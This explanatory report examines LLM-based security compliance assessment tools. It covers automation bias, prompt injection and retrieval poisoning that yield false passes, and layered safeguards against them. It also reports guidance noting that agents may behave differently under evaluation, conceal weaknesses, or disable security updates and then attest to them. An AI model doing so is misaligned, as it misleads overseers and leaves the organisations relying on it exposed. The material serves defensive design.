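Professionals may defer to AI advice less than students and volunteers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for differences such as experience with AI, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the reviewed studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that found none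 all involved experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the others used paid online volunteers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

A security manager has more reason to check the tool's output, because they may be blamed if it is wrong. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports that 50% of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when an AI mistake causes a security failure. In another 18%, responsibility is unclear or belongs to nobody.

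### The case for relying on the tool

Without the tool, the assessment would often fall to a person, who can also make mistakes, or to nobody. Human assessors can believe a false policy too, and they disagree with one another, as the wide spread of scores in the CIS Controls study shows. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which intelligence experts' judgement was unreliable.

Help from an LLM can also prevent more errors than it causes. In Tariq and colleagues' study, good advice corrected 28 answers and bad advice made eight correct answers wrong. Participants detected 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with the LLM. Part of that gain may be due to practice, because everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first.

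Pekaric and colleagues also found that LLM users did better on routine tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised one genuine email as harmless, compared with 18% of the students without an LLM. Their advantage was less consistent on the harder task of matching defences to threats. LLM users often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) against newly discovered software flaws, where it offers little protection.

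The case for using such a tool is strongest for organisations that would otherwise assess very little. In the Ponemon Institute's survey, organisations assessed only 36% of their suppliers. A tool that sometimes gives a false pass may still find weaknesses in the remaining 64% that nobody would have found without it.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how accurate such a tool has to be. A control worth adopting brings a net gain of $20,000 a year, while a useless one wastes $40,000. If an organisation would adopt no controls without the tool, following its recommendations pays off as long as more than two in three are right. If the tool fails to recommend a good control, the organisation is no worse off than before, unless it drops other precautions because of the clean report.

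Deliberate manipulation weakens this argument because the tool's errors are no longer random. A supplier with poor security has more reason to manipulate the assessment than one with good security, so the false passes could be concentrated among the most dangerous suppliers. A supplier can also deceive a human assessor, but a trick that works on one person may not work on the next. Many customers may use the same tool, so a single trick could work on all their assessments.

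Small organisations have the most to gain from automated advice and are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. They could limit the damage from a distorted output by using the tool only for summaries, but somebody would still have to decide which controls to adopt, and these organisations often have no one with the knowledge to do so.

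## Which safeguards keep a distorted finding from becoming a decision?

A distorted finding does harm only when somebody acts on it, so an organisation can add checks between the finding and the decision. David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk and advises developers to rely mainly on limits set by ordinary software, like those in the isolation designs described above. If an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

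The data-masking control from earlier sections can illustrate what each check does. Suppose a company uses a tool like ReCon to assess its customer-support department. The department's policy says that staff see only the last four digits of a card number, but their screens show the full number. The tool marks the control as passed, and a filter for injected instructions finds none.

### Reading settings instead of documents

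The most direct check is for a program with a read-only account to read the masking setting in the support system and compare it with the required value. In the example, the program finds that masking is off, so the company rejects the passing result.

The comparison should not involve a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that connected tools can send arbitrary instructions back to a model. Settings can also contain free text written by someone else, such as a rule's name.

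A live check covers only the systems connected to it. If masking is on in the main support system but off in an older one that nobody connected, the check won't catch the false pass. The setting may also change after the check. Many controls have no setting, since only 34 of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002 are technological. Some of the others leave evidence in computer systems, such as training records, but no setting shows whether staff escort visitors.

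Live checks need a connection to each system, which someone has to build and maintain, and the account that reads the settings becomes a target for attackers. The six agencies recommend giving such accounts only the access they need and credentials that expire when the job is done. A supplier may reasonably refuse to give every customer this kind of access, so live checks are easier to use for internal assessments.

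### Requiring a citation for every pass

The agencies also recommend that an AI agent show where the key parts of its answer came from. An assessment tool could follow a stricter rule and record a pass only with an exact quotation and its location. An ordinary program can then check that the quotation appears in the assessed party's document. In ReCon's tests, several models mistook the wording of the ISO requirement for the policy's own. The quotation check would reject a pass based on that mistake if the model quoted the ISO wording, because the program would not find it in the policy.

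The support department's false statement would get through because the quoted sentence is in the policy. But the citation would show a reviewer that the pass depends on one sentence the department wrote itself, with no setting or test to support it.

A citation can also mislead, because the tool may quote a genuine rule but omit an exemption that appears 30 pages later. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that has retrieved documents may still rely on what it learned in training without making that clear.

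A rule that relies on quoted passages takes little effort to apply, but it works only for passes. When a tool reports that a control is missing, it has no passage to quote, so a reviewer has to search the documents to confirm the gap. The assessed party will usually do that search itself, because it has a reason to challenge a false fail.

### Getting a second source

Some claims, such as the claim that staff restored the backups last month, cannot be checked by reading a system setting. For these, the organisation can refuse to record a pass on the assessed party's word alone. In the masking example, a screenshot from the department would still be the department's own evidence, but an auditor who sat beside a support worker for five minutes would see the full card numbers.

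The agencies suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This may catch random mistakes, but two models that read the same false policy could easily both accept it. NIST (2025) similarly notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that models that screen inputs and outputs may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor.

The second source's answer also has to reach the person who decides. MORSECORP's outside consultant found the correct security score, but the company left the wrong one on the official record for another 11 months. A customer can reduce this risk by asking the consultant or auditor to report to it directly.

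This check probably takes the most staff time, because it involves people on both sides. It makes the most sense for controls whose absence would do serious harm.

### Approving and saving the corpus

An organisation can require someone other than the author to approve each change to the retrieval corpus. This works best for the framework library, which rarely changes and has an official text for comparison. NIST describes a similar check for training data, in which the publisher supplies a hash so that anyone who downloads the file can check it. A hash is like the authentication codes described above but uses no secret key. Checking a library's hash would likewise reveal the removal of one of the 93 controls.

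Approval would not stop the support department's statement, because the approver would see an ordinary policy from an authorised author. Approval also causes delays, which matter most for threat reports. A company with thousands of suppliers could not have someone read every upload, but it could require approval only for documents that affect more than one assessment.

Saving each version of the corpus can shorten the time a false statement does harm, although it does not stop the statement either. When somebody notices the full card numbers on the screen, the company can look up and reopen every finding that relied on the policy sentence. This would be especially useful on platforms that copy one answer to several frameworks, like those Kekatos and colleagues examined.

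Investigators can also use saved versions to test whether a particular passage caused a pass, by running the assessment with and without it and comparing the verdicts. They should repeat both runs several times, because the same prompt can produce different results.

An exact rerun requires the original model, prompt and settings as well as the documents. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, its customers will be unable to repeat findings made with that model. Tools that run a downloaded model, such as ReCon, avoid this problem. The main drawbacks of archiving old evidence are the storage it requires and the risk to confidentiality, since the archive describes the weaknesses of many organisations in one place.

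### Planted test cases

An organisation can test its tool on invented cases with known answers. For data masking, it could use a policy that doesn't mention the control, a copy with a false statement added, and another copy with a test instruction added. The unaltered policy shows how often the tool wrongly reports the control as covered when nobody has tampered with the text.

Such a test would show in advance that the tool passes any policy that contains the right sentence, and that the organisation needs other evidence for claims about what happens in practice. It would not correct the finding about the support department.

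A perfect score on a small set of cases is weak evidence. If a tool gets all n cases right, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For 60 cases, p is about 5%. The rate against a real attacker could be higher, because this calculation assumes the test cases resemble real attacks. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve. It also recommends that researchers try to break the defences they propose.

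Results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model or the prompt, so the organisation has to repeat the tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that LLM agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is a reason to make test cases look like ordinary ones. Staff must also keep the invented test documents out of the live index, or the organisation will poison its own corpus.

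The same method can test the people who review the tool's findings. If a manager adds a known false pass to a batch of 50 findings and the reviewer approves it, the review is not working as intended.

### Human review of dropped controls

The six agencies advise that a system's designers or operators, not the AI agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. They recommend approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Dropping or postponing an important security control clearly has a high impact.

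A false pass can have the same effect without looking like a decision to drop a control. In the masking example, the report lists the control as in place, so nobody proposes to cancel or delay it. A rule that covers only recommendations to reject a control would miss this case, so the rule also has to cover passes that remove an important control from the list of remaining work.

Checking a few findings at random is unlikely to catch a distorted one. A random sample of 10 of the 93 controls has an 11% chance of including data masking. If the company instead checks every pass on the 15 controls it considers most important, and data masking is one of them, the reviewer will always see a pass on that control.

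The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the policy. A reviewer who only rereads the sentence about the last four digits will probably approve the pass, but will not if they also look at the support system's settings or a support worker's screen. Earlier sections described how people tend to defer to automated advice, and telling reviewers which evidence to obtain makes that less likely.

David C quotes a design rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier cannot approve itself, so under this rule a model that has read the supplier's documents could draft a finding but not approve the supplier.

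### Does review cancel the time saved?

Checking the tool's work may take up the time it was supposed to save. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* raises a related problem with AI agents, which can act faster than people can review their actions. An assessment tool can avoid this by waiting for approval before anything changes, but then the reviewer's time limits how much work the tool can do.

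How much time the tool saves depends on what the reviewer checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor needs 20 minutes per control to search the policies by hand, or 31 hours for 93 controls. The tool passes 60 controls, and checking the cited passage for each takes four minutes, or four hours in all. The 15 most important passes also need a live check or a second source, which takes 30 minutes each and adds 7.5 hours. The review then takes 11.5 hours, saving 19.5. The saving would disappear only if at least 54 of the 60 passes needed the longer check.

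This comparison slightly understates the tool's benefit, because an assessor who only read the policies would not have looked at any settings or screens. The extra 7.5 hours produce better evidence than the manual assessment did. But the calculation leaves out the work of setting up the tool and assumes that citations are easy to check. If reviewers had to reread the policies for every control, they would save nothing.

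### What official guidance and audit rules require

Most official guidance on these problems is voluntary, and NIST describes its taxonomy that way. The taxonomy covers the poisoning of a RAG system's documents and indirect prompt injection, including how injected text can make a system summarise its sources wrongly or hide some of them. David C points out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks for LLM applications.

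NIST is still preparing more specific guidance. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt its control catalogue to several kinds of AI. NIST dropped "Securing AI Systems" from the project's name in October 2026 because an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays for LLM assistants and AI agents are still only proposed. NIST has published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is a different kind of system.

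*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, comes closer to the subject. One of its three focus areas is the use of AI to improve cyber defence, including the difficulties of relying on AI. This area covers defence in general, but it could include assessment tools.

Audit standards addressed evidence from interested parties long before LLMs. International Standard on Auditing 500, which covers audits of financial statements, requires auditors to evaluate whether information produced by the audited company is reliable enough for their purposes. According to its guidance, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from independent outside sources, or when the auditor watches someone apply a control instead of asking about it. By that reasoning, a policy stating that data is masked is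 weaker evidence than checking the screen where the data appears.

| Guidance or rule | Most relevant advice | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| NIST control overlays | Not yet written for LLM assistants or agents | Nobody yet |
| Megas and colleagues | Manage the risks of using AI in cyber defence | Nobody; it is a voluntary draft |
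| OWASP list | Treat prompt injection as the leading risk | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| David C | Limit what the system can do; avoid LLMs where the remaining risk is intolerable | Nobody; it is advice |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Check critical outputs against several sources; require approval for high-impact actions | Nobody; it is advice |
| International Standard on Auditing 500 | Evaluate the reliability of the audited company's information | Auditors whose work falls under the standard |

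None of these documents specifically covers tools that judge security compliance. The one binding rule in the table applies to financial auditors, not to software vendors or companies that assess their own suppliers. An organisation could still apply the same requirements to its tool, for example by writing them into the vendor contract.

### The dispute over automated attestation

Many companies rely on outside reports as a second source. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation, had undermined such reports by faking evidence, writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper scrutiny, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant.

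These claims remain allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) discusses the consequences if they are true, including possible liability for companies that relied on the certifications. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver has not independently verified them but considers them specific enough to take seriously.

Although the accusation does not involve prompt injection or a deceived model, it matters here because an outside report is useful as a second source only if it is independent. If one company collected the evidence and also wrote the auditor's conclusions, agreement between the two would prove nothing. A customer would do better to ask the auditor which controls it tested and how.

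Kashyap (2026) raises a similar question about independence in the title of a TechRadar opinion piece, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* Attesting to a control means formally stating that it is in place, and customers and regulators may rely on that statement.

There is a good case for using agents to gather the evidence. An agent could check the settings of hundreds of systems against the requirements every day, while a human auditor might examine a small sample once a year. The agent could therefore detect within a day that somebody had switched off masking.

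Somebody has to answer for the final statement if it is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent's actions. They warn that it can be hard to trace which agent caused an error when several contribute to a result, and that an agent may conceal weaknesses it discovers.

An agent that manages a control is a particularly poor choice to attest to it. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize uptime, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. If the same agent also attested that updates were in place, it would be assessing its own decision to turn them off. The agencies recommend separating agents' roles and preventing agents from altering logs, so that a separate program or person could discover the missing updates.

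Their general advice is to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Collecting settings through a read-only account might qualify. Signing a statement that lets a supplier handle customers' card numbers probably would not, so a named person should check the evidence and sign the statement.
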